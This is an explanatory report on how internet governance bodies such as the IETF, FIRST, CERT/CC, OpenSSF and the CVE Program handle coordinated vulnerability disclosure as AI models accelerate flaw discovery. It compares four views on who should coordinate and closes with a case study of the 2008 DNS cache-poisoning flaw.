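# Can the Internet's Technical Governance Bodies Coordinate Defenses Against AI-Enabled Attacks?

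## The bodies and the path from a flaw to its repair

No central authority looks after the internet's security, so the work falls to mostly voluntary, mostly non-governmental organizations known as technical governance bodies. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes standards for the internet's protocols. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) brings together the groups that handle security emergencies. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) works on the security of open source software, which anyone may copy and change. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, helps researchers and software makers deal with difficult flaws. The CVE Program assigns each published flaw a standard ID number. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates domain names. These bodies can gather people, publish and advise,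 but they can rarely order anyone to act.

In 2026 AI models began finding software flaws faster than people could repair them. *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that six weeks after the AI company Anthropic launched its cybersecurity model Mythos, researchers and partner organizations had used it to find more than 23,000 flaws in over 1,000 open source projects. Attackers can use such models too. In an AI-enabled attack, a model finds a flaw, writes the exploit (the code that takes advantage of the flaw) or runs steps of the intrusion. The target is ordinary software, such as a mail server or a phone's operating system.

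Flaws in AI systems themselves, such as wording that makes a chatbot ignore its safety rules, are a different problem and have their own reporting channels. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve of these channels and defined "flaw" broadly enough to include harms that involve no attacker. CERT/CC accepts reports of flaws in both AI systems and ordinary software, but the route for ordinary software is much older and more heavily used.

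### One flaw, step by step

Suppose an open source library that unpacks compressed files has a flaw. Three volunteers maintain the library. Linux distributors ship it, cloud companies build it into their services, and many firms run it without knowing. A specially made file can make the library write past the end of its allotted memory, so an attacker who gets such a file onto a server can run code there.

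The usual way to deal with a mistake like this is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells the people who can fix the flaw, and the public hears only when a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts an international standard into a sequence from discovery to deployment. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* gives maintainers practical instructions.

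The process starts when somebody finds the flaw. That could be a user, a paid tester, an academic or a person running an AI model. The process can fail at this first step, because the finder may never report the flaw. OpenSSF acknowledges that people sometimes have reasons to keep quiet, including money. If the finder is an attacker, the maintainers may learn of the flaw from a break-in. Such a flaw is a zero-day, meaning that attackers are already using it when it becomes public.

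An honest finder now needs a private way to reach the three volunteers. A well-prepared project keeps a security policy next to its code, with an email address or a private form. Companies can put the same details in a file called security.txt, whose format the IETF published in 2022. Many projects have prepared nothing. On GitHub, which hosts much open source code, the private form works only if the maintainers have switched it on. A finder with no contact may post the flaw in public or give up.

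New rules about AI can also hinder repairs. Most vulnerability reports to the free desktop project GNOME (2026) now contain AI-generated text, which some of its member projects ban. GNOME's security tracker used to forward reports to those projects. Now its coordinator closes the report and tells the maintainers it exists, although they ordinarily can't see confidential issues there.

The next step is triage, which means checking whether the report is real, new and serious. OpenSSF advises maintainers to acknowledge a report within a day or two and then ask whether the behavior compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. Often it doesn't. The software may be working as intended, or the report may describe an ordinary bug. In a project with five or fewer maintainers, those people are also the whole security team, so they have to fit triage around the rest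 of their work and perhaps their paid jobs. Triage stalls when nobody can reproduce the problem, when the reporter stops answering, or when there are too many reports. The surge of reports in 2026 causes delays at this stage first.

If the flaw is real, the maintainers and the finder agree on an embargo, the period during which everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret. Google's default deadline is 90 days, CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets 45 days whether or not a fix exists, and GNOME has cut its own deadline to 30 days. These deadlines are usually starting points for negotiation, because a long embargo gives maintainers time but also carries risks. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) is a joint guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency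 and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. It warns that an attacker may find the same flaw independently while the maintainers work, and that a leak becomes more likely as more people share the secret.

The maintainers write the fix in private, because an attacker watching the project's public code could spot the change and work backward to the flaw. Working in private means fewer people review the patch, and at the time of OpenSSF's guide, GitHub's private workspaces could not run a project's automated tests. Compatibility also matters, because many users will put off installing a new version that forces them to rewrite their own programs. If a fix is not finished when the embargo ends, OpenSSF prefers releasing a partial patch that makes the attack much harder over releasing none, and a public warning without a patch over silence.

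While the work goes on, somebody requests a CVE identifier from a CVE Numbering Authority, an organization that may assign identifiers to flaws within its own scope, usually its own products. If no other authority covers a small open source project, it can ask MITRE, a US nonprofit that administers the CVE program. Many organizations follow CVE records and never read the announcements of individual projects, so they can miss a fix that has no identifier.

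At this point the fix exists only in the original project. Most users get the library from a distributor that packages it or a company that builds it into a product. Distributors need time to prepare and test their own versions, so the maintainers may warn them a few days early. For open source operating systems, the main channel is a pair of private mailing lists. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out their rules. An embargo may last at most 14 days, and the administrators prefer less than seven. Members may use what they learn only to fix the flaw for their users, and must not even hint at it elsewhere. To join, a distributor needs at least a year's public record of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public, plus someone established in the community to vouch for it.

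These lists warn distributors late in the process. In August 2026 a reader of a public security mailing list asked whether they duplicated Akrites, a new open source defense project at the Linux Foundation. Perron (2026), who directs the Akrites response team, agreed with another participant that they did not, because distributors hear about a flaw only after the project has checked and fixed it. Openwall (2026) counted 139 reports to the lists from January to October 2026, with a median embargo of 6.73 days. One report in June gave distributors a week's warning of 18 advisories from curl, a tool that programs use to transfer data. Some embargoes end early. "Dirty Frag", a Linux flaw with a planned five-day embargo, became public in under four hours. Many affected companies get no advance warning at all. A firm that builds the library into an accounting program, for example, does not qualify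 for the lists, so it learns of the flaw only when the public does.

On the agreed day, the maintainers release the new version and publish an advisory, the numbering authority publishes the CVE record, and the distributors send out their packages. A good advisory lists the affected versions, the severity of the flaw and any way to reduce the danger without installing the fix. Vendors sometimes repair a flaw without mentioning it, which CERT/CC calls a silent fix. It warns that far fewer users install such fixes. Withholding technical detail from the advisory does not help much, because attackers can compare the old code with the new. OpenSSF estimates that it delays them by a few days at most. After publication, attackers may therefore be able to exploit the flaw before the people who run the software install the fix.

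Operators have to install the fix. They may not know that they have the library, or they may fear that an update will break something that works. CERT/CC maps what the finder, reporter, vendor, coordinator and deployer each do in every phase, and only the deployer has a role in deployment.

### Who the bodies are

Several organizations played a part in that story, but none was in charge. Between them, they convene people, give things common names, write standards, and fund work, though each has a different mix of these powers.

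CERT/CC and FIRST both go back to the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that disabled much of the internet in November 1988. The US defense research agency DARPA responded by setting up CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon that same year, as Houle (2007) recounts in *FIRST*. CERT/CC began as a general emergency team. In getting flaws fixed, it coordinates the hard cases, such as when a maintainer never answers or a flaw affects dozens of vendors at once. Its staff decide which cases to take and turn away some valid reports. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* lists low severity and lack of time or resources among the reasons.

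Once CERT/CC takes a case, it coordinates the work on the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform it built. Coordinators used to exchange encrypted emails, but now the reporter, the vendors and CERT/CC's staff log in to work on a shared case. CERT/CC promises a response within three days. Vendors need an account to see reports about their products, and reporters need one to talk to the vendors.

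CERT/CC's main means of pressing vendors is its deadline. Vendors know that it will normally publish a flaw after 45 days, even if there is no fix. It shortens the period if attackers are already using the flaw and lengthens it if the repair means changing a standard or a core part of an operating system. CERT/CC argues from experience that if no responsible coordinator publishes, frustrated finders will do it themselves to force the vendor to act, often with a working exploit attached. That is a sensible argument, but it assumes that a vendor can respond to pressure, which three volunteers with a full queue may not be able to do.

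FIRST grew out of the response to the 1988 worm, which by its own account was uncoordinated, with teams duplicating one another's work and reaching conflicting solutions. More teams then formed, divided by language, time zone and convention, and another major incident followed in October 1989. Houle dates FIRST's creation to 1990, while FIRST (2018) gives 1989. It is a membership association whose members elect its board. A team that wants to join needs two existing members as sponsors and must go through a site visit. This caution goes back to the early incident responders, whom Slayton and Clarke (2020), in *Trusting Infrastructure*, describe as a tight-knit community that struggled to keep up with the growth of attacks yet could not easily trust newcomers. FIRST has still grown more than one might have guessed. It had 188 members in 41 countries in 2007, and SecurityBrief UK's *FIRST marks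 record growth in global cyber defence* (2026) reports more than 820 teams in over 110 countries by January 2026. Members include national teams and those of companies such as Google and Airbus.

FIRST also maintains three standards used along the path from a flaw to its repair. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. A flaw can score high on one and low on the other, so an operator without time to install every patch can use both scores to decide which to install first. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of color labels that show how widely recipients may share information. The distributors' lists, for instance, use the amber label with extra restrictions of their own. All three standards are voluntary, and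 they work because many people use them.

The CVE Program, which began in 1999, gives flaws common numbers. Without them, two companies could discuss the same flaw under different names, or different flaws under the same name. A Board sets the program's direction. According to its minutes, its members in January 2026 included people from Cisco, MITRE, CISA and a hackers' group in Austin (CVE Board, 2026). MITRE is the secretariat and runs the infrastructure, and CISA has sponsored the program for decades.

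Below the Board, the CVE Program is a hierarchy headed by two "top-level roots", CISA and MITRE. Beneath them are further roots, including Google, Red Hat and the Japanese coordination center JPCERT/CC, which oversee numbering authorities of their own. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, became the root for European entities in November 2025. Roots recruit and train numbering authorities and make sure they follow the program's rules. This delegation has let the program grow from 24 numbering authorities in 2016 to 453 in 2025, by CISA's count. The rules govern how the authorities assign numbers, but they don't require the vendor or project whose flaw receives a number to repair it.

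OpenSSF is the youngest of the group. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)* traces it to 2020, when three overlapping efforts merged, one at the Linux Foundation itself, one founded by GitHub's security lab and one started by Google and others. Microsoft, IBM, JPMorgan Chase and Red Hat were among the founding members. The Governing Board controls the budget, and a Technical Advisory Council is responsible for the technical work as a whole. Neither directly runs the individual working groups and projects, which anyone can join for free. OpenSSF can bring people together, publish guides like the one the volunteers in the example would use, and raise money for technical work. It has no authority over the compression library, whose maintainers can ignore the guide and keep their role.

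ICANN, a California nonprofit founded in 1998, coordinates the top level of the domain name system, the part that ensures an address ending in .com or .org leads to only one place. Its board decides, with advice from governments, on policies developed by groups representing registries, businesses, users and others. ICANN would have no part in repairing the compression library, but it matters when attackers register domain names to trick people or control infected machines.

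### What the IETF can and cannot fix

The IETF dates from 1986. It has no formal membership, and anyone may take part as an individual. Its working groups decide by rough consensus rather than by vote, mostly on public mailing lists. A chair judges whether the group has dealt with the objections, even if some people still disagree. The resulting standards are voluntary, and the IETF disclaims any power to "control, or even patrol" the internet. *IETF Mission Statement* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines a standard as a description of how to do something, for people who choose to do it, and the IETF does not try to require or police its use.

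Repairing a flaw in a standard takes time. If the three volunteers have made no mistake but the protocol their software follows is flawed, every program that follows it correctly is vulnerable. The reporter first identifies the document at fault and checks whether the working group behind it still exists. If it does, the reporter writes to its mailing list. The group can issue a short correction if the change is minor. A larger change needs a revised or new document, and if the group has closed, the area directors (the people who manage each field of IETF work) may have to charter another group.

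It also happens in the open, which fits poorly with coordinated disclosure. The IETF's usual process for fixing a flaw begins with a report to a public mailing list, which attackers can also read. Reporters who do not know where else to turn can write to a private email address. The security area directors sort those messages as best they can and may then forward the substance to a public list. The IETF's steering group, the IESG, proposed the address in its *Call for Community Feedback* (2020), which described the rest of the procedure as current practice that people perhaps did not apply consistently.

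The IETF's larger limit is its scope. It can repair a protocol's design or the operational advice in its documents, but it doesn't build or maintain implementations, certify products, or pay bounties to people who find flaws. If the mistake is in somebody's code, the vendor or maintainer has to deal with it, and the IETF "does not have a formal means to reach these parties". So it can publish a corrected standard and still have no way to find out who needs it. CERT/CC can fill part of that gap because it has contacts at vendors and a platform for bringing them into one case, but it cannot rewrite the standard. A serious protocol flaw therefore needs work from both bodies, although neither can instruct the other.

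Almost no body along the path has the fifth power, the power to compel. ICANN comes closest. Since 2024, its contracts with the registries and registrars that sell domain names have required them to act against domains that serve phishing or malware, but this obligation doesn't extend to software. Otherwise, compulsion comes from governments. CISA and its partner agencies cite a US directive that requires federal civilian agencies to publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which puts a similar duty on suppliers who operate in the European Union. The same agencies concede that expectations vary for open source maintainers. The EU act does not cover volunteers who give their code away outside any commercial activity, such as the three people in the example.

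## Four views of who should coordinate

Almost nobody involved in finding and fixing a flaw can order the others to act, so somebody has to persuade them to work together. In 2026 people disagreed about who that should be. Some wanted to strengthen the bodies that already coordinate this work. Others wanted governments to take charge, and a third group wanted the AI companies and large software vendors to do so. Many open source maintainers wanted less central coordination and less secrecy. Several people who defended one of these views accepted parts of another.

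### Strengthen the existing bodies

The case for the existing bodies is that common systems and trust take a long time to build, and these bodies already have both.

Chris Gibson, the chief executive of FIRST, argued for common systems in Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST CEO Calls for Global CVE Collaboration amid AI Vulnerability Tsunami* (2026). If the United States and the European Union ran separate databases with separate identifiers, operators would have to track both. Gibson feared this outcome when ENISA announced a European database in 2025, and he welcomed the agency's later decision to join CISA and MITRE at the top of the CVE Program. He thinks several databases could serve their own users if they work together as one federated system.

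Katie Moussouris, a longtime disclosure expert who runs Luta Security, made the argument about trust to Cybersecurity Dive in August 2026. People who report an unrepaired flaw are handing over information that an attacker could use, so they need to believe that the recipient won't leak it or fail to act on it. Moussouris pointed out that researchers, maintainers and vendors have built up decades of trust with CERT/CC and have working relationships with CISA. The US Treasury has neither the relationships nor the mission, yet it oversees Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse, which collects flaw reports, removes duplicates, checks them and passes them on for repair. A new organization can't quickly match a record of handling confidential reports for more than thirty years.

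People who hold this view see the AI companies as newcomers and want to bring them in. Gibson would rather have them "inside that tent" than outside it, publishing findings that make responders' work harder. They could, for example, join the CVE Program as numbering authorities. Gibson said he would be surprised if Anthropic and OpenAI had not done this by the end of 2026, but that the decision was theirs.

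All of this assumes the bodies can grow, and Gibson and Moussouris both have doubts. Moussouris said CERT/CC doesn't have the money for enough analysts to handle a program of Gold Eagle's size. Without more analysts, reports could wait weeks or months for a first look. Gibson said he would have loved Anthropic and OpenAI to follow the usual disclosure process, but he didn't know how it would work at the scale and speed at which AI finds vulnerabilities. He also thinks there are too few good vulnerability researchers.

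The remedy depends on whether the bodies are short of staff or their process is too slow. More money would solve much of a staff shortage. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the US Department of Homeland Security, takes roughly this position. He told Cybersecurity Dive that he saw no clear need for a separate clearinghouse when the government could put more resources into existing ones. If the process is too slow, extra analysts would shorten the queue only for a while, so some people who want to keep the common system also want to redesign it. When the US standards agency NIST asked how to modernize its National Vulnerability Database, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* with four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE ecosystem.

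### Let governments lead

Governments have powers that voluntary bodies and companies lack. They can order their own agencies to install a fix, spend public money on a hospital's defenses, prosecute attackers, and use secret intelligence about what those attackers want. People who want governments to lead think defenders now need all of these powers.

President Trump used several of them in Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). He gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance to speed up the defense of civilian agencies. The guidance was also meant to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. He gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle, in consultation with CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National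 Cyber Director. He also directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which no standards body could do.

Maintainers and operators can't fix everything at once, and a government may have intelligence that could change what they should fix first. It may know, for example, that a foreign military is looking for a way into power grids or that a criminal gang has started targeting a new industry, which a flaw's severity score wouldn't show. The experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive were skeptical of much of Gold Eagle but liked the idea that it could raise awareness of new patches. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the security company Chainguard, called telling people about a flaw and what to do about it "a really important role for the government".

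The best-known joint warning came from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On June 22, 2026, the heads of six of its cybersecurity agencies, including CISA and the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, signed a call to action for business leaders. They expected frontier AI models, the most capable ones, to exceed what industry was preparing for, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They asked boards to treat security as their own responsibility and listed five urgent steps:

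- Take systems offline if they don't need to be exposed.
- Install patches faster.
- Deal with old software that no longer gets support.
- Tighten control over who can access what.
- Rehearse the response to a break-in.

This supports government leadership less than one might expect, because the agencies asked for a response from the whole of society and did not claim the coordinating role for themselves. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* noted that the agencies cited no secret sources and that outside experts had been giving similar warnings for months. However, national agencies can do more than warn. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, describes a program in which the NCSC uses frontier models itself, works with vendors who have tested them, and turns what it learns into advice for businesses and government.

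*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a fuller plan. The executive branch would act as a clearinghouse, setting priorities and sharing guidelines. CISA would design a system for tracking breaches, then hand the routine work to a new federally funded research center. Congress would require or strongly encourage thorough checks of government and civilian networks, and would pay for help to open source projects, small businesses and utilities. The plan still relies heavily on private companies, because CSIS also wants a coalition of them to help secure these weaker groups, ideally with a push from the government.

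Supporters of government leadership disagree about whether its measures should be mandatory. Trump made cooperation with the clearinghouse voluntary and ruled out using the order's section on frontier models to create mandatory licensing for new AI models. In October the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, warned against overregulation and urged closer cooperation with industry (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). Two weeks later Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds pressed the administration for mandatory federal standards and independent testing of AI models (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

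Both sides must assume that the government has the right people and that outsiders will trust it. Experts told Cybersecurity Dive that the Treasury lacks the expertise to manage a clearinghouse. CISA has more, but Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no sign that the agency is involved in the government's latest AI security project. People outside the United States have further reasons for caution. Trump's order describes an "America First cybersecurity effort", although the software in question is used everywhere, and gives a consulting role to the NSA, which collects foreign intelligence and may have its own uses for an unpatched flaw.

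### Let AI companies and large vendors lead

AI companies decide who gets to use their strongest models. Large software vendors employ people who can write patches and already have ways to deliver them. Defenders may be short of models, engineers and money, and these companies have more of all three than the technical bodies do. Their supporters can also say that the companies have already started.

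Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026) counted at least five industry initiatives that appeared within about two months in mid-2026. IBM and Red Hat committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to Lightwell, which repairs the versions of open source packages that its business customers run. Chainguard's Athena began when two banks, BNY and JPMorganChase, told the company that AI models were finding flaws in open source packages that the banks weren't equipped to fix. Another initiative, the Linux Foundation's Akrites, helps the original open source projects.

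Athena shows what companies can do when they control so many parts of the process. Its members pool the flaws they find. Chainguard writes patches in private and gives members repaired versions of the software, while members that run networks and platforms block attacks where no clean patch exists yet. The coalition then coordinates disclosure to the original projects. By early July it had processed more than 40,000 flaws, 42% of them critical or high in severity. That count comes from Chainguard and doesn't measure how many repairs reached the original projects.

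The companies argued for a larger effort in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter released on August 27 (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). It had nearly 130 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, IBM and CrowdStrike, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge*. They expect AI-enabled attacks to become far more common and sophisticated within months, but they argue that AI also lets defenders repair weaknesses that have built up for years. In their view, organizations that act during this "defenders' window" could end up safer than before, and sharing would increase the benefit because one organization's tested fix can protect many others.

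The signatories then ask something of everyone:

- **Every organization** should treat defense with the urgency of a live incident and fix its most dangerous weaknesses first.
- **Security companies** should test defenses continuously and give hands-on help to the operators of critical infrastructure.
- **AI companies** should provide access to models, money and training, and should disclose flaws privately with verified fixes.
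- **Governments** should coordinate defense at the local, national and international levels, fund essential services that can't pay, and impose costs on attackers.

The last request makes it harder to read the letter as a bid for leadership. The signatories want companies to do much of the work and pay for much of it, but they leave coordination to governments. They name no sums or deadlines. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI made more specific commitments. It will subsidize access to its cyber models for public bodies, nonprofits, open source maintainers and infrastructure operators. It also offers a program for authorized partners to use its models to test companies' defenses and report weaknesses privately, and it will keep publishing security tools and findings.

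Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of Corridor, a company that secures AI-written code, is more skeptical of new government institutions. "There's no need for the government to step in here," Stamos told Cybersecurity Dive about Gold Eagle, adding that the private sector was doing a great job. Stamos pointed out that Congress had already given CISA the job of raising awareness of flaws, before Trump hollowed out the agency, ended an important way for it to collaborate with others and froze many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. Stamos does want the government to "restaff" CISA and rebuild those relationships. Corridor helped create Athena, so Stamos has an interest in the private effort.

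Company leadership works for everyone only if companies repair software for people who aren't their customers. In September 2026 Lightwell's service for fixing newly reported flaws was open only to its founding partners, and Athena's members get repaired software before anyone else hears of the flaw. Both also work with the original projects, so the wider public may benefit later. Gibson noted that Anthropic and OpenAI want market share and gain from showing what their models can do. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, told Infosecurity Magazine that starting and promoting a community project is much easier than running coordinated disclosure at scale. He is waiting for public evidence of disclosures.

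### Depend less on coordination and secrecy

Coordinated disclosure works only if a vulnerability stays secret long enough for someone to write a fix. Many open source maintainers think AI has made this unlikely.

Bachmeyer (2026) set out the reasoning in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, part of a discussion on a public security mailing list in May 2026. An embargo takes maintainers effort and can delay the fix, and it helps them only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. But if one person found the flaw by running a tool, somebody else can run the same tool. An honest finder will send the maintainers a duplicate report, while an attacker will start using the flaw before the embargo ends. So a duplicate report may be a reason to drop the embargo and hurry the fix.

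The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has gone furthest in this direction. Linus Torvalds, the kernel's founder, complained in May that its private security list had become almost unmanageable because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The kernel's *Security bugs* documentation now requires people to treat any bug they find with AI's help as public.

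Central services can also develop backlogs. Willison (2026) quoted Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the open source project rclone. The project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. About three-quarters of the recent reports were worth looking at. GitHub used to assign CVE identifiers in two or three days but now takes three or four weeks, so Craig-Wood releases fixes without waiting and marks the identifier as pending.

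Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reached a similar conclusion after repairing a flaw in a web library that let visitors request files outside the folder a website meant to share. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes receiving a private report and then asking an AI model to look for similar flaws. The model found several, and his AI agent wrote a working exploit in under a minute. He then opened the proposed fix to public review, which normally takes a few days. About ten minutes later, his own website began receiving requests that matched the flaw.

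Madhavapeddy believes that automated systems are watching public code for changes like his. That is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't prove it, because automated scanners try this kind of request on websites all the time. His experiment with the AI model is stronger evidence, because the model needed only a rough idea of where to look and didn't depend on the public fix.

People who agree that vulnerabilities no longer stay secret for long still disagree about what to do. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) argues that AI weakens the case for long embargoes, citing a recent Linux flaw that a second researcher independently reported nine hours after the first. It argues that AI also undermines the Linux custom of fixing serious bugs in public without drawing attention to them, because a model can now easily check every change for signs of a security fix. It proposes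 very short embargoes that get shorter over time, since AI also helps defenders write fixes faster.

Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux maintainer, predicted "the death of embargoes" but still withholds some information. He removes unneeded details from his notes on each change and then releases the new version quickly. Perez (2026), a developer of the Linux distribution Debian, objected that this hides security fixes from people downstream, the distributors and operators who use a project's code and need to know which changes matter in order to pass them on. A reader of Schneier (2026), *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, listed Madhavapeddy's proposals, which also involve some secrecy. They include developing fixes in private, shipping continuously, and blocking attacks in the network before users have updated.

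Jeremy Stanley (2026) was at first tempted to assume that other people could easily find any flaw an AI model had found, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. A day of discussion made him more cautious. One objection he noted was that public AI services are slow and expensive. Somebody with enough time and money could find any flaw, so AI's ability to find one is weak evidence of how soon an attacker will. He decided to keep telling his colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary.

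The weakest premise of this view may be that fast repairs reach users fast. Google can send small updates directly to Chrome users. Madhavapeddy points out that the maintainers of OCaml or Docker, a tool for packaging software, can't do the same because they don't control the machines where people run their software. If operators take a month to install a fix, publishing it sooner may give attackers a longer head start.

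### What each view predicts

The four views lead to different predictions about the disputes over coordination. Supporters have stated some of them, and the rest follow from the views' premises.

| Disputed point | Strengthen existing bodies | Governments lead | AI companies and vendors lead | Less coordination and secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The historical record | Past emergencies went better where responders already knew and trusted one another. | Voluntary efforts reached willing organizations, and the rest needed government pressure or help. | The companies that controlled the affected software and networks did most of the effective work. | Coordination was slow, and leaks or independent finders cut embargoes short. |
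| The bottleneck | Trusted bodies have too few analysts, and more staff would clear much of the queue. | Hospitals, utilities and other weak operators can't act on fixes without guidance and money. | Projects lack engineers and AI tools to write and test fixes, and companies can supply both. | Maintainers lose time to private handling, duplicates and waiting for central services. |
| Secrecy | Embargoes still help among people who trust one another, though they may need to be shorter. | Officials can protect reports and combine them with secret intelligence. | Coalitions can protect their members before a flaw becomes public. | Others soon find the same flaw, so long embargoes mostly delay repairs. |
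| Norms | AI companies will adopt common rules if the bodies bring them in. | Some companies will follow voluntary rules, but others may need legal pressure. | Companies will set the practice through access to their models and shared methods. | Each project will make its own rules, and others will copy those that work. |
| Number of clearinghouses | One common system is best, or several that share identifiers. | A government clearinghouse should set national priorities and work with private ones. | Several can coexist if companies agree on who handles what. | Most reports should go straight to maintainers, with no central stop. |
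| Money | Steady funding from more sources would let the bodies grow. | Public money must protect those who can't pay. | Companies will pay because they depend on the software and sell its defense. | Money and AI tools help most when they go directly to maintainers. |
| Legitimacy | It comes from a long record and broad participation. | It comes from law and public accountability. | It comes from results. | It comes from maintainers' responsibility for their own code. |

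## What past emergencies show

Supporters of each view can cite an emergency as evidence. Six cases between 2008 and 2024 are documented well enough to compare who brought people together, what authority they had, how long the work took, what leaked, and how many systems were repaired. Repair is the least documented of these, and in most of the cases it also had the worst results.

### The 2008 DNS flaw

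The Domain Name System (DNS) translates web addresses into the numeric addresses of machines. When someone types a web address, a server called a resolver looks up the numeric address and stores it temporarily in its cache. In cache poisoning, an attacker gets the resolver to store a false address, so the resolver sends people looking for that site to the attacker's machine.

Engineers had seen cache poisoning as early as 1989, but it was hard to carry out because a forged reply needed the right transaction ID, one of 65,536 possible numbers, and resolvers reused stored answers, which gave an attacker few chances to guess. Early in 2008, while looking for a faster way to deliver video, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky noticed that an attacker could get almost unlimited guesses. His test attacks took as little as ten seconds, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart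 of the Internet* (2008).

The mistake was in the design of DNS, so no single vendor could fix it. Kaminsky called Paul Vixie, president of the Internet Systems Consortium, a nonprofit that maintains the most widely used DNS software. Vixie understood the flaw within a minute and told him never to describe it over a cell phone again. They then invited experts from companies such as Microsoft and Cisco, over whom they had no authority, to a meeting on Microsoft's campus on March 31. Santa Clara Magazine's *Internet We Have a Problem* reports that 16 people were there, many of whom had flown in without knowing why.

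CERT/CC handled the vendor outreach that an informal group of friends could not. *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008), CERT/CC's own case study, describes how its staff first sent vendors a survey that gave no details of the flaw, to find out which of them had written their own DNS software. The staff then sent a technical description and a timetable. They contacted about 150 vendors.

The experts in the room chose a stopgap. They wanted a simple change that administrators would accept, so they did not change the meaning of DNS messages. Every query has a transaction ID and leaves from a numbered port, and the reply must come back to the same port. Most resolvers picked one port when they started and kept it. The patch made them pick a new, unpredictable port for each query, so a forger has to guess the port and the transaction ID at once.

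Faber puts the number of usable ports at about 2 to the power of 14, or 16,384. A guess that used to succeed once in 65,536 tries therefore now succeeds about once in 1.07 billion (65,536 times 16,384). For a resolver that draws on nearly all 65,536 ports, the odds are close to one in 4.3 billion. This makes the attack much slower but does not remove the flaw.

Because a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, the vendors released theirs together on July 8, 14 weeks after the meeting. Kaminsky announced that a flaw existed, kept the details for a conference talk in early August, and asked other researchers not to speculate in the meantime. Many of them resented this. Administrators had to decide whether to patch a critical system on the word of a researcher who was also promoting a talk, and the patch conflicted with some corporate firewalls. Two prominent skeptics changed their minds only after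 Kaminsky explained the flaw to them privately.

The details stayed secret for 13 days after the announcement. On July 21 the researcher Halvar Flake published a guess about the flaw. A fuller explanation then appeared on the site of Matasano Security, where one of the two former doubters worked. The company soon took it down, but copies had spread. Exploits were public by July 23, and by July 30 CERT/CC had confirmation of attacks. Schneier, in *The DNS Vulnerability*, thought a leak was inevitable because too many people knew about the flaw and others were clever enough to guess it. One researcher, Pieter de Boer, found it 51 hours after the announcement, according to Dark Reading's *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat*.

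Faber concluded that the long private phase had added very little risk, which fits the evidence, since no attack came to light during those 14 weeks. But judging by de Boer's 51 hours, the danger seems to start rising when people learn there is something to find, even if they have no details. Vendors can spend months preparing a patch in private, but operators have to install it quickly once it is public.

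Most operators took a while to install the patch. Faber's team monitored network traffic to see which resolvers still used a fixed port, which left them vulnerable. Among resolvers serving home users, 70% were vulnerable at the start and 47% after the first weekend, with little change the week after. Among a set of organizations' own servers, the share fell from 62% to 25% in a month. Kaminsky said in August that 30 to 40% of the internet's name servers were still open to the attack. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *25C3*, he later said proudly that about 75% of systems had been patched, when the typical share would have been perhaps half. By these estimates, at least a quarter of systems remained unpatched, even though the flaw was one of the most publicized of its time.

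A more lasting remedy already existed in the Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC). The owner of a domain signs its records cryptographically, so a resolver can reject a forged answer even if the attacker guesses correctly. Kaminsky began advocating for DNSSEC within months. The root zone, the top of the system, was first signed in 2010, and CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* describes the latest replacement of its main key as smooth and predictable.

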